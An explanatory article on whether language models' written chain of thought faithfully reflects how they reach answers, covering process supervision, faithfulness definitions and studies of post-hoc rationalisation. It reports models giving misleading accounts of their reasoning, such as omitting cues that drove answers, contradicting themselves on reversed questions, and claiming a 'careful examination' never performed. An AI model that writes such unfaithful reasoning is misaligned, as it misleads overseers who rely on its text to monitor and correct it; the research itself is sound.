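# Whether the reasoning steps a language model writes reflect how it reaches its answers

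## Written reasoning and what supervising it is meant to achieve

A language model is a neural network that continues text. Many current models write out intermediate steps before answering a question, and researchers call this text the model's chain of thought. It reads like a record of how the model reached its answer, and developers use it to find out why a model did something odd and to catch misbehaviour with automated monitors. They have also sometimes trained models on human judgements of the individual steps. The value of these uses depends largely on whether the chain of thought is faithful, meaning that it accurately represents the process that produced the answer.

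Reading a model's written reasoning cannot settle whether it reflects how the model reached its answer. A fluent, correct derivation can precede an answer that the model reached some other way. Understanding how this can happen requires some knowledge of how these models generate text.

### How a model writes

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words, numerals and punctuation marks. The network turns each token into a list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers. In each layer, an operation called attention mixes in information from earlier tokens, and a further calculation then transforms each token's numbers separately. The numbers the network computes along the way are called its activations. One run through all the layers is called a forward pass, and it produces a probability for every token the model could write next. The software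 draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the network again on the longer text.

*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) gives an example of written reasoning, using a problem from AQuA, a collection of multiple-choice algebra word problems. Among an invented people, the Huhulians, 30% own at least one television, and 24% of those owners have at least four. The task was to find what percentage of all Huhulians own at least four, choosing from five options. The prompt ended with an invitation to think step by step. The model wrote that 30% own a television and 24% of those own at least four, so the share is 0.24 × 0.3 = 0.072 = 7.2%, which is choice D. When asked for the single most likely answer, it gave D.

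When the network was about to write "7.2%", its input already held the question and the line "0.24 × 0.3 = 0.072", so it only had to convert the decimal to a percentage. When it was about to write the letter D, the input also held "7.2%", so it only had to find that figure in the list of choices. Each pass can do a small part of the work and add the result to the input for the next pass. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) call this working memory in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*.

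### Why the text can carry the reasoning, and why it need not

A forward pass can do a vast amount of work side by side, but only a limited number of operations one after another, because the stack has a fixed number of layers. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, put figures on the limit. They count the longest chain of simple operations that a network can perform between one readable token and the next. For the smallest model they worked through, Google's Gemma 3 1B, the upper bound is

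4370 + 8 · log₂ T

where T is the length of the text in tokens. That comes to 4,490 operations at the greatest length the model accepts, and the corresponding figure for the much larger Gemma 3 27B is 11,662. The logarithm comes from attention, which has to add up contributions from all T tokens, and adding T numbers in pairs takes log₂ T rounds. A longer prompt therefore hardly deepens the pass: doubling its length adds eight operations. Writing a token adds a whole new pass.

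Theorists have worked out how much the extra passes can add to what a model can compute. Nearly all current language models use an architecture called the transformer, and *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) shows that writing T steps raises the number of serial computations a transformer can perform from its fixed depth to T. In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) found that the gain depends on how the number of steps grows with the input's length. If it grows logarithmically, the gain is slight. If it grows in proportion to the input, the model can recognise every pattern that a machine with a fixed, finite memory can recognise, which (on standard conjectures) it could not do without the steps. If it grows polynomially, the model can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer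 solves in polynomial time.

The proofs tend to use the same method, which the survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) describes. The transformer imitates a simple step-by-step computer and uses the tokens it writes to keep track of that computer's state and memory, so the chain of thought is the computation. But these theorems show only that some setting of the network's weights could work this way, and a trained model may work differently.

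The accuracy gained from written reasoning varies with the difficulty of the task. Lanham and colleagues' model, an assistant with 175 billion parameters, answered 28% of the AQuA questions correctly without written steps and 43% with them (guessing would give 20%). On easy grade-school science questions, it scored 96% either way, so the reasoning it wrote for those questions when prompted is very unlikely to be why it answered them correctly.

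A model may be able to answer even the Huhulian question without writing out the multiplication. A quarter of 30 is 7.5, and only one of the five choices, D, is close to that. A network that made this rough estimate inside a single pass could favour D from the start, and the exact calculation it then wrote would be correct but irrelevant to its choice. Attention also carries information between passes by giving later tokens access to activations computed at earlier ones, so partial results can move forward without being written down. But they can only move upward through the layers, which means a long enough chain of operations must eventually go through the text. As Korbak and colleagues point out, this guarantees that some of the reasoning on a hard task appears in the chain of thought. Other relevant reasoning may still be missing from it.

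How much computation a model can do in one pass depends on the network's design. Kahn (2026), in *Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth"?*, reported that OpenAI had built part of its Astra model to run text through the same layers repeatedly before producing the next token. More repetition lets a model do more work without writing it down. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that the depth of the company's frontier models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's (quoted in Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026, *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*). That paper's measurements of openly available models show depth rising slowly over recent years, roughly in step with the number of layers. Given these figures, the account above still holds, with a somewhat longer pass. It would fail for designs that feed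 activations, instead of tokens, back into the bottom of the network, which exist as research proposals.

### Instruction-tuned models and reasoning models

The model that answered the Huhulian question was instruction-tuned, meaning its developer had trained it to follow requests, and it wrote out steps because the prompt asked for them. A reasoning model has been further trained, by reinforcement learning, to write at length before it answers. In reinforcement learning, the model produces many attempts, and training makes the kinds that earned a reward more likely. *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (2025) describes the usual method, in which the rewards come from mathematics and programming tasks that a computer can check.

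Reasoning models also separate their thinking text from the answer. DeepSeek-R1, an openly available model, writes its thinking between an opening and a closing marker. *When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?* (2025) explains that the program checking for correctness receives only the final response. The developers of HyperCLOVA X THINK trained a single model to respond with or without written reasoning. The template in the *HyperCLOVA X THINK Technical Report* (2025) either inserts a block of reasoning before the response or leaves it out.

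Users may never see the thinking. OpenAI has hidden it since o1-preview, its first reasoning product. Pachocki (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, gives the main reason as protecting the text from pressure to supervise it. If training rewards only the results and leaves the reasoning alone, he argues, the chain of thought has no direct incentive to hide a bad intention. (A lesser reason was to stop others from training their own models on it.)

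This difference in training affects how far to trust the text. Korbak and colleagues note that when an instruction-tuned model reasons on request, its chain of thought has been under the same pressure to look helpful and harmless as everything else it writes. Training shapes a reasoning model's chain of thought mainly through its usefulness in reaching a rewarded answer, much as it shapes the activations. This removes one pressure to write a pleasing account but adds none to write a complete or even legible one. An experiment on one kind of model therefore does not settle how far to trust the other's reasoning.

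### Process and outcome supervision

Outcome supervision gives a model training feedback only on its final answer, while process supervision gives feedback on each reasoning step. On the Huhulian question, an outcome grader checks only that the model chose D, whereas a process grader marks each line right or wrong. If the model had written that 0.24 + 0.3 = 0.072 and still chosen D, the outcome grader would have passed it, but the process grader would have marked that line wrong.

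A model can reach a correct answer through faulty reasoning. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) compared training on final answers with training on reasoning steps, using grade-school problems. A model trained on final answers alone got 23.5% of the problems wrong, almost the same as the 22.3% for a model trained to imitate full solutions written by people. People then checked the reasoning behind correct answers and found mistakes in 19.8% of the first model's solutions and 11.4% of the second's. Both figures are rough because the checkers often disagreed. In one solution, chosen as a particularly bad example, the model had to work out how many face masks a man uses in two days. It wrote that he "goes out 6 face masks every day" and that "there are 2 days in a day", and arrived at 12, which is correct.

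The best-known case for process supervision is OpenAI's *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023). Paid labellers marked each step of model-written solutions to competition mathematics problems as positive, negative or neutral, producing about 800,000 labels. The researchers trained a reward model to predict those labels, then used it to pick the most promising of many solutions to each test problem. The chosen solutions reached the right answer 78.2% of the time. A reward model trained on final answers fell well short of that and did only slightly better than taking the most common answer.

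Lightman and colleagues also argued for process supervision on safety grounds, writing that it "directly rewards an aligned chain-of-thought" and encourages models to follow a process that humans endorse. OpenAI's announcement, *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023), repeated the point for a wider public. *FindTheFlaws* (2025), which introduces datasets for research on overseeing AI, takes Lightman and colleagues' result to suggest that feedback on the chain of thought can guide models to more faithful reasoning. All three assume that feedback on the visible steps is feedback on the process that produces the answers.

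The experiment did not test that premise. Lightman and colleagues kept the model that wrote the solutions fixed and trained only the one that graded them. Their results show that step labels make a better grader, but not how step feedback would affect the way a model reaches its answers. Uesato and colleagues had already warned that written reasoning need not represent a model's internal reasoning, which mostly happens in the activations. A labeller sees only the text. OpenAI's current policy is to leave the steps unsupervised, but the company relies on a similar premise when it reads them, since Pachocki describes monitoring the chain of thought as a way to observe a model's "internal process" as well as its actions.

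The premise could fail if the model settles on its answer before writing its steps. The steps appear before the answer, but, as Lanham and colleagues point out, this order does not imply that the steps caused the answer. If the model had already settled on D in its first pass over the Huhulian question, the multiplication is post-hoc reasoning, and a labeller who approves it has approved an explanation that played no part in producing the answer.

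It could also fail because the text leaves out something that affected the answer. Suppose the prompt had included a remark that a professor favours D, and the model chose D because of it. The written solution could stay exactly the same, without mentioning the remark, and a grader checking each step would find no errors.

The model may also do the work without writing it down. Its layers could carry out the multiplication while the text only restated the question or said that the choices deserve careful thought. Feedback on that text would change what the model writes before its answer, but might not change how it does the arithmetic.

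## What it means for written reasoning to be faithful

Researchers defined faithfulness before models routinely wrote out their reasoning steps. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) discusses explanations of language software in general, such as heat maps that mark the words a model relied on. It defines faithfulness as how accurately an explanation represents the model's reasoning process, and plausibility as how convincing the explanation is to people.

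Jacovi and Goldberg give an example of how an explanation can be convincing without being faithful. One component of a system makes a decision, and another, trained on explanations that people wrote, produces a text to go with it. Training makes the text sound human, but nothing ensures that it reflects how the decision was made. They think such an explanation may be the worst case when a judge relies on it to understand why a system predicted that a defendant would reoffend. A chain of thought is more closely linked to the answer because the same network writes both, but that alone does not make it faithful.

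### Correct or readable text can be unfaithful

If the model chose its answer to the Huhulian question from a rough estimate and then wrote out an exact multiplication, the text would be correct but unfaithful. If it miscalculated 0.24 × 0.3 as 0.72 and picked the choice nearest to 72% because of that line, the text would be wrong but faithful. In *Measuring AI Reasoning*, Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) treat faithfulness and the validity of the steps as separate things to evaluate.

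Faithfulness also differs from readability. *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution* (2026) distinguishes how easy a chain of thought is to follow from how much the model uses it. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) give an example from a geometry problem in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*. While solving it, the model wrote two remarks checking its work, one about a possible error in the setup and one about a possibly misplaced point. The researchers restarted the model many times from before and after each remark and counted how often it reached the same final answer. The remark about the setup made no difference, while the one about the point raised the share from about 52% to about 94%. Both remarks are easy to read, but their wording doesn't show which one affected the answer.

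### Why readers cannot mark it

Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that human judgement should not be used to measure faithfulness. People who understood the model well enough to judge an explanation of it would not need the explanation. Gold labels (reference answers supplied by people) do not help either, because they record what the model should have done. A faithful explanation of a mistake has to describe the mistake. The step labels that Lightman and colleagues collected have the same limitation.

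A useful explanation is not necessarily faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a heat map that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would trust the sensible-looking maps and make better decisions, even though the maps had nothing to do with how the model worked.

An experiment supports their doubts about human judges. In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) showed 80 people reasoning that two open models had written for easy arithmetic problems. Each question marked one sentence and asked which of four earlier sentences, if deleted, would make the model write something different there. The researchers had found the correct answers by deleting sentences and rerunning the models. Participants were right 29% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from guessing.

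In one question, the marked sentence was "Each sprint is 60 meters." It depended on "Hmm, let me break this down step by step", not on the earlier sentence that gave the sprint's length. Deleting a filler phrase like this can change which thought comes next without changing the calculation, so the 29% result may underestimate how well people follow the calculation.

Researchers therefore have no ground truth to check against. *SIFT* (2026), which proposes a way to detect unfaithful reasoning, describes true faithfulness as something nobody can observe directly. Researchers approximate it by constructing cases, such as ones where a planted cue decides the answer but the written reasoning doesn't mention it, or by asking experts to audit the reasoning. Jacovi and Goldberg's objection applies to these audits.

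### Three assumptions and a matter of degree

Jacovi and Goldberg found three assumptions underneath the indirect tests that researchers use instead.

The model assumption is that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. Under this assumption, a method of explanation is unfaithful if it gives different explanations for two models that always make the same predictions. A single explanation is unfaithful if following it leads to different decisions from the model's. Researchers can check this by giving people the input and the explanation and asking them to predict the model's output.

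The prediction assumption applies the same idea within one model, which should reach similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar. If renaming the Huhulians left the answer at D but produced a quite different written method, that would be evidence that the written reasoning is not faithful.

The linearity assumption is that some parts of the input matter more than others and that each contributes independently. This assumption justifies tests that erase the supposedly important parts and check whether the decision changes.

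Jacovi and Goldberg report these assumptions without endorsing them, and counterexamples are easy to find. Two programs can sort every list identically by different methods. The lines of a chain of thought are also rarely independent. Deleting "0.24 × 0.3 = 0.072" from the Huhulian solution leaves "7.2%", which still points to D. When a text fails a test, the reason may be a false assumption in the test rather than unfaithful reasoning in the text.

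Jacovi and Goldberg also object to treating faithfulness as a yes-or-no question. An explanation is simpler than the process it describes, so it loses information and must diverge from that process on some inputs. Anyone can therefore find a counterexample, and they call a strictly faithful explanation a "unicorn". They would rather judge whether an explanation is faithful enough to be useful for particular models, tasks and kinds of input. A developer might then trust a model's written steps on competition mathematics but not on science questions that the model answers equally well without them.

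### Influence through the text or around it

More recent work states the idea in terms of cause and effect. In *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, Jia, Benton and Easley (2026) divide an episode into the prompt P, the chain of thought C and the answer A. The prompt can influence the answer through the chain of thought (P → C → A) or directly (P → A). Attention makes both paths possible.

Whether a model's answer follows from its written steps can depend on the task. In *How Likely Do LLMs with CoT Mimic Human Reasoning?*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) altered GPT-3.5's instructions and its written steps separately and checked whether the answers changed. On grade-school word problems, only changes to the steps had a significant effect. On long additions, only changes to the instructions did, so the model produced the steps and the answer separately from the prompt. On a set of logic questions,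 both kinds of change had an effect. *Correlation or Causation* (2025), which extends the analysis to the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, concludes that a language model's behaviour is most likely a mixture of reasoning and explaining.

Jia and colleagues derive three conditions from the picture of two routes:

- Sufficiency: the written reasoning alone determines the answer. Formally, H(A | C) is low, where H is entropy, the uncertainty about the answer that remains for someone who has read only the reasoning.
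- Completeness: the written reasoning contains everything in the prompt that affected the answer. Formally, I(P; A | C) ≈ 0, where I is the information that the prompt would still add about the answer for someone who has read the reasoning.
- Necessity: changing the written reasoning would change the answer. Transcripts alone cannot establish this, because a model that ignores its own text can produce the same transcripts as one that relies on it. Someone has to alter the text and see what happens.

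A text can meet one condition and fail another. If the model had settled on D before writing the multiplication, the text would be sufficient, since any reader could get D from it, but not necessary. Suppose instead that the written steps narrowed the choices to B and D, and a professor's remark in the prompt then tipped the model towards D. The text would be necessary but not complete. A model that answered D to every question would pass the test of completeness trivially, because nothing in the prompt affected its answer. (Researchers have several ways of putting numbers on these conditions, which do not always agree.)

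The formula for completeness is weaker than the definition in words. I(P; A | C) can never exceed H(A | C), so a text that fully determines the answer passes, whatever it omits. Suppose the professor's remark led the model to write a one-sided argument that ends in "so the answer is D" and never mentions the remark. The text would pass, because someone who had read it would learn nothing more about the answer from the prompt. The formula detects only influence that bypasses the text, so it would miss the remark's influence, which acted entirely through the text.

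### Hard cases

Bao and colleagues replaced the numbers in GPT-3.5's working with random digits. Its accuracy fell from 74% to 2% on word problems, but only from 78% to 76% on long additions. So the model used the steps on the word problems even though they were false, while on the additions it mostly reached the right sum despite the wrong numbers in its working.

Any definition of faithfulness that requires good reasoning has difficulty with models that reason badly. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) list soundness, meaning conformity with proper standards of reasoning, among their requirements for a faithful explanation. But they don't treat it as a strict requirement, because a model can itself reason incorrectly.

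A model can also write correct steps but compute the answer differently. Barez and colleagues recount how researchers traced the activations of Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59. The network combined something like a lookup table, for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60, with features that did more exact arithmetic. When asked how it had got the answer, the model described adding digit by digit and carrying. This explanation came after the answer, so the model could not have needed it to reach the answer, and it also misdescribed the computation. If the model had written out the carrying first, then used both the written working and the internal shortcut, the text would have been accurate but incomplete. Barez and colleagues use the phrase "lossy, not false" for reasoning that omits a shortcut in this way.

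A model can settle on an answer before it writes any reasoning and still explain accurately why it chose that answer. In *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics*, Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2025) added cues to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a particular option. When a cue changed the model's answer, they measured the probability the model gave to the new answer after each written step. For QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, this probability was already high before the first step and stayed high, even when the model wrote that it was following the cue. In those cases, the written reasoning probably did little to produce the answer, but it correctly named the cue as the main cause.

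The reverse happened with a smaller model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs. Its written steps made the cued answer more likely but did not mention the cue. Lewis-Lim and colleagues conclude that either influence or faithfulness can occur without the other.

Whether a text describes the process is therefore a separate question from whether it takes part in the process. Jacovi and Goldberg's definition is about the first question, and necessity is about the second. Someone investigating why a model misbehaved needs an accurate description, which post-hoc reasoning can provide. A developer who hopes to change how a model reaches its answers by correcting its written steps needs those steps to take part in the process.

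### Text as working memory

Written reasoning can also help produce an answer without describing how the model reached it. *State over Tokens* (Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues, 2025) treats written reasoning as the state of a computation, meaning the information that one pass of the network leaves for the next. It compares the model to a person solving a problem on a whiteboard, whose memory resets every ten seconds and who can add one word before each reset. This person would write down results without the calculations behind them, and might use abbreviations that nobody else could follow.

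A text can be both necessary and sufficient for an answer and still be useless as an explanation. In the Catalan numbers, which begin 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42, each term follows from all the earlier ones. A program that computes one term at a time and appends it to a list needs the first five terms to reach 42, but the list does not explain 42 because it does not contain the rule. Another program could add ten to every term before writing it down and subtract ten before using it, so its list would run 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, 52. Changing an entry would change the result, and the list and the code together would determine the answer, but a person who read the numbers at face value would be misled.

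The example shows only that this is possible. But Levy and colleagues raise the hypothesis that models may tend to use words in line with their usual meanings because they learn from a lot of ordinary language, which would make an elaborate private code unlikely. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) compares chain of thought to a person thinking out loud, whose spoken steps feed back into the reasoning. Words used that way could both serve as working memory and provide a partial record of the reasoning.

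Attention carries unwritten partial results from one pass to the next, so the model can keep more information than its written reasoning shows. Levy and colleagues call the tokens the sole carrier of information between passes, which is true in the sense that the network could recompute all its earlier activations from them.

Reasoning text may improve a model's answers without explaining how the model reached them. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out that models learned to produce reasoning that led to the answer, but could reach that answer without following the steps they wrote. To make the text explanatory too, developers would have to train it for both purposes. Levy and colleagues expect these purposes to conflict, since the most efficient notes may be unreadable and a clear narrative may leave out what the model needs on its next pass.

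### Behaviour and internal computation

The evidence needed to show that written reasoning is faithful depends on whether the claim is about the model's behaviour or what happens inside its network. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026), a study of models that control vehicles, calls faithfulness "behavioural" if an observer can assess it from the written traces alone. Establishing "mechanistic" faithfulness requires interventions showing that the intermediate steps influenced the model's output.

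*How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026) gives a similar pair of definitions for short synthetic problems, each with a prompt, one intermediate step and a solution. Under the weaker definition, the model's step and solution only have to match the true ones. Under the stronger one, researchers replace the step with one that does not follow from the prompt, and the model's solution has to follow from the replacement. A model that solved each problem straight from the prompt and also wrote the correct step would meet only the weaker definition.

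In *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) distinguish two kinds of faithfulness test. Contextual tests change the prompt or the written steps. Parametric tests remove the knowledge behind a step from the model's weights and check whether the answer changes. Only the parametric tests examine the model's internals, but they cover just the knowledge that the text states, so they miss anything that influenced the text without appearing in it.

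Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, look for the concepts inside the network that support a direct answer and check whether the chain of thought uses the same ones. Some of the shared concepts that drove the answer never appeared in the written reasoning. *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (2026) similarly treats faithfulness as a relation between how information moves through the network and how it is gradually expressed in words.

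Inferring a model's internal process from its behaviour relies on Jacovi and Goldberg's model assumption, that the same outputs imply the same reasoning. If a model's answers respond to more kinds of change as we would expect from its written reasoning, fewer other processes could explain those answers, but this evidence can't prove that the model used the reasoning it wrote.

### Whether chain of thought is an explanation

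Barez and colleagues require a faithful explanation to reflect the model's internal process, but not to record every operation. It must be a correct causal abstraction, meaning a simplified account that correctly identifies the factors that mattered and how they relate. They also require that the reasoning be sound, that each step bear on the conclusion, that the conclusion depend on the reasoning, and that the text disclose every critical cause.

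Barez and colleagues argue that current chains of thought often fall short of being faithful. In experiments, models follow cues that their written reasoning leaves out, and they correct errors in their written steps without the text showing the correction. The argument also rests on architecture, because a transformer performs many calculations at once and may reach the same result by several routes, while a text gives one sequence. To find the square root of 144, a network might recall that 12 × 12 = 144, apply a method for calculating square roots and match the question to similar ones, all in parallel. Barez and colleagues conclude that chain of thought without further verification is not enough to explain a model's answer.

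One paper argues that many researchers overlook the possibility that a model's written reasoning doesn't reflect how it reaches its answer. It used GPT-4o to classify excerpts from 1,000 papers on chain of thought, and found that 21.7% of the papers relied on the written reasoning as an account of the model's computation. Among 35 papers on medical AI, the figure was 40%.

The experimental part of the case is stronger than the architectural part. Barez and colleagues' definition allows an explanation to leave out parallel detail, so a text that mentions only the multiplication could be faithful even if hundreds of components contributed to it. Faithfulness depends on whether an omitted route made a difference to the answer, which the architecture alone cannot show. Zaman and Srivastava (*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, 2025) object that an omission may only make an explanation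 incomplete, as any prose summary must be. The disagreement is partly about definitions, since Barez and colleagues count completeness as part of faithfulness and Zaman and Srivastava do not.

Barez and colleagues defend holding models to this standard even though people also rationalise. They argue that investigators can check human testimony in critical fields against documents, that training can push a model to hide its aims in its activations, and that it can be ethical to inspect a model's internals in ways that would be wrong with a person's thoughts. They concede more to the view that the written steps are a necessary part of the computation on hard tasks. On those tasks, they accept that the text may be more causally involved in the answer and that, with suitable validation, it can serve as an explanation or part of one.

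## Reasoning written after the answer is settled

Post-hoc rationalisation happens when a model settles on an answer internally and then writes reasoning that justifies it. The answer influences which facts and arguments the model includes. The reasoning can still look like an ordinary derivation because the steps appear before the answer.

Reasoning steps don't necessarily cause the answer that follows them. The network may compute an answer while it processes the prompt, and attention can carry that answer forward to the passes that write the steps and the final answer. The steps will then agree with the final answer without having helped to produce it. To detect this, researchers need to either find a pattern of answers that the written steps can't explain or examine the activations from before the steps begin.

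### The same answer to opposite questions

In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2026) looked for such a pattern in models' responses to plainly worded questions, without planting cues or editing the reasoning. Suppose a model answers Yes to both "Is X bigger than Y?" and "Is Y bigger than X?", and gives reasons each time. If it does this repeatedly on a type of question where it generally favours Yes, that preference explains its answers better than its reasons do.

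The researchers built 4,834 pairs of reversed questions about 29 kinds of fact, such as the release dates of films and the latitudes of towns. They chose fairly obscure items, checked the values against at least two sources, and used a language model to remove ambiguous questions. Fifteen models from six developers wrote ten responses to each question, reasoning step by step before answering Yes or No. A sixteenth model, trained only to continue text, served as a baseline.

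A pair counted as unfaithful if it met three criteria:

- The model's accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points.
- Across all questions making the same comparison (which of two books is shorter, for instance), the model's answers leaned towards Yes or No by at least 5 percentage points. Half the correct answers were Yes, so an unbiased model would not lean either way.
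- The question with the lower accuracy was the one whose correct answer went against that lean.

In one pair of questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash often contradicted itself about the Ajay River, in India at about 23° north, and the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina at about 24° south. When asked whether the river is south of the salt flat, the model correctly answered No in 198 of 200 responses. Its stated reason was that India is in the northern hemisphere and Argentina in the southern. The same comparison shows that the salt flat is south of the river, but when asked whether it is, the model answered No in 126 of 200 responses. Many of these responses gave the reason that the two places are on different continents, so one cannot meaningfully be south of the other.

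Accuracy fell from 99% to at most 37% when the order of the names was reversed. A reader who saw only one of the responses might accept its argument. Reading both shows that the model applied a standard to one question and dropped it for the other. Neither response mentions that the order made a difference.

The rates varied widely between models:

| Model | Unfaithful pairs |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 13.49% |
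| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7.42% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 6.54% |
| Llama 3.1 70B (the baseline) | 3.25% |
| Llama 3.3 70B Instruct | 2.09% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without extended thinking | 1.84% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 1.23% |
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 0.37% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.37% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking for up to 64,000 tokens | 0.25% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.14% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking for up to 1,024 tokens | 0.04% |

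Reasoning models generally did well, though the instruction-tuned GPT-4o matched DeepSeek-R1. The baseline did worse than its instruction-tuned counterpart, Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, so training models to please users can't be the whole cause.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 0.04% amounts to two pairs, and is this low partly because the model was cautious about answering. With the smaller thinking budget, it failed to commit to an answer at least once in ten attempts on 27% of the questions. With the larger budget, that figure dropped to 6.5%, and the model sometimes made up reasons for a Yes or No on questions it had previously declined to answer.

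Most of the robustness checks supported the results. GPT-4o-mini's rate stayed between 12.7% and 13.7% when the researchers varied the randomness of its responses. When a stronger model judged which answer each response gave, it agreed with the original judge 99.3% of the time. The models ranked in the same order under twenty different combinations of thresholds. Letting the models answer "N/A" lowered most rates slightly, although Claude 3.7 Sonnet's rose from 1.84% to 2.01%.

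The lowest rates are less certain. For the eight models with the fewest unfaithful pairs, the researchers collected 100 responses to each question in those pairs, and on average 76% of the pairs still met the criteria. Some of the rest had probably met them by chance. A human annotator judged 2% of the pairs that survived filtering to be ambiguous. That matters little for GPT-4o-mini, but 2% is higher than the rate of unfaithful pairs for any reasoning model near the bottom of the table. One of Claude's cases depended on the area of Mérida, which is 27 square kilometres according to Spanish Wikipedia and 59 according to the English version.

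### Biased answers or biased recall

Arcuschin and colleagues themselves raise a rival explanation. Changing the wording of a question may change which facts the model recalls, and the answer may then follow from those facts. In that case, the written reasoning would be a faithful record of a process that started from a wrong fact.

Some cases fit either explanation. When Gemini 1.5 Pro compared the lengths of two novels, it always gave *House of Leaves* about 700 pages. It usually gave *The Great Hunt* more than 800 pages when asked whether that book is longer, but about 600 when asked whether *House of Leaves* is longer. The stated figures therefore supported answering yes to both questions.

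A case involving two films is harder to explain by recall. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, using extended thinking, evidently didn't know when the Tamil film *Puratchikkaaran* came out, since it gave dates ranging from 1987 to 2013 in answer to five direct questions. Yet it answered Yes in 23 of 25 responses when asked whether the film came out later than *Taal*, which it correctly dated to 1999, and in all 25 when asked whether *Taal* came out later. If the model had picked dates at random, its answers would have been mixed. The wording of the question may still have prompted the date, but if the prompted date nearly always supports a Yes, the effect is hard to distinguish from rationalisation.

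Arcuschin and colleagues also reply that the model sometimes kept its facts and changed its argument, as with the Ajay River, which differences in recall can't explain. Among the eight models with at least 30 unfaithful pairs, this happened in a median of 18% of those pairs, while in another 52% only the facts changed. The 18% is rough, since an automated rater sorted the pairs and people agreed with only about a third of its verdicts that an argument had changed.

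For the other reply, the researchers trained a probe, a simple classifier, on Llama 3.3 70B's activations while the model was processing the prompt, to predict how far it would lean towards Yes on each type of question. On question types left out of its training, the probe accounted for 67% of the variation in that lean. This figure is somewhat inflated because it was the best result from a search over many layers and positions, but it suggests that part of the lean exists before the model writes down any fact. The researchers still say they have not established the direction of causation.

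### Illogical steps towards a correct answer

Arcuschin and colleagues also examined solutions to problems from the Putnam, a very hard mathematics competition. They looked for what they call unfaithful illogical shortcuts, which are clearly invalid steps that help the model reach its answer and that it doesn't acknowledge. They used 215 problems whose answers are hard to guess, and kept only the solutions that reached the right answer. A language model answered eight yes-or-no questions about each important step, including whether the step made an obviously invalid deduction and whether a later step retracted it. A person then reviewed the flagged steps.

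A problem from 2024 asks for which positive integers n the equation 2aⁿ + 3bⁿ = 4cⁿ has a solution in positive integers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without extended thinking, found a solution for n = 1. For n = 2 it tried one set of values, which failed. It then wrote that, after "careful examination of the constraints", it had found no solutions for any n ≥ 2. The correct answer is indeed n = 1 only, but the text contains no such examination.

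Shortcuts like this appeared in 18.8% of that model's correct solutions, and in 4.4% when it used extended thinking. The rate was 3.7% for DeepSeek V3 and 1.2% for DeepSeek-R1. For two Qwen models, it was 8.7% for the instruction-tuned model and 2.4% for the reasoning model.

This is weaker evidence of rationalisation than the reversed questions. A model that really did generalise from one failed attempt would write much the same text, and that text would fairly reflect its bad reasoning. The researchers argue that the strongest models know such steps are illogical. In a separate chat, Claude 3.7 Sonnet marked a step as clearly illogical in all 13 of its own solutions with confirmed shortcuts. But it did the same in 40 of its other 56 correct solutions, so these judgements are weak evidence of what it knew. When the researchers had the model try those 13 problems twice more, 17 of the 26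 new solutions contained shortcuts, and only five of the 17 reached the right answer. In the other 12, the model can't have been using the shortcut to justify a correct answer it already had.

### Reading the answer before the reasoning

Researchers have to look inside a model to find out when it settles on an answer. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) examines five instruction-tuned models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. The models answered four kinds of yes-or-no question: whether a sentence contains an anachronism, whether an action is socially acceptable, whether a statement about sport is plausible, and whether a conclusion fits a few premises. Each prompt ended with "Let's think step by step:", and the researchers recorded the model's activations at the final colon, before it had written anything.

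Their probe is a single direction among the activations. Using 500 training questions for each task, they averaged the activations for questions that the model went on to answer yes, did the same for no, and subtracted:

w = μ_yes − μ_no

To predict the model's answer to a new question, they measured how closely the model's activations pointed in the direction of w. They report accuracy as AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen question the model answered yes scores higher on this measure than a randomly chosen one it answered no. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

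| Task | AUC across the five models | Accuracy of Gemma 2 9B without and with written reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 0.988 to 1.000 | 87.4%, 87.8% |
| Social acceptability | 0.993 to 0.998 | 89.8%, 88.6% |
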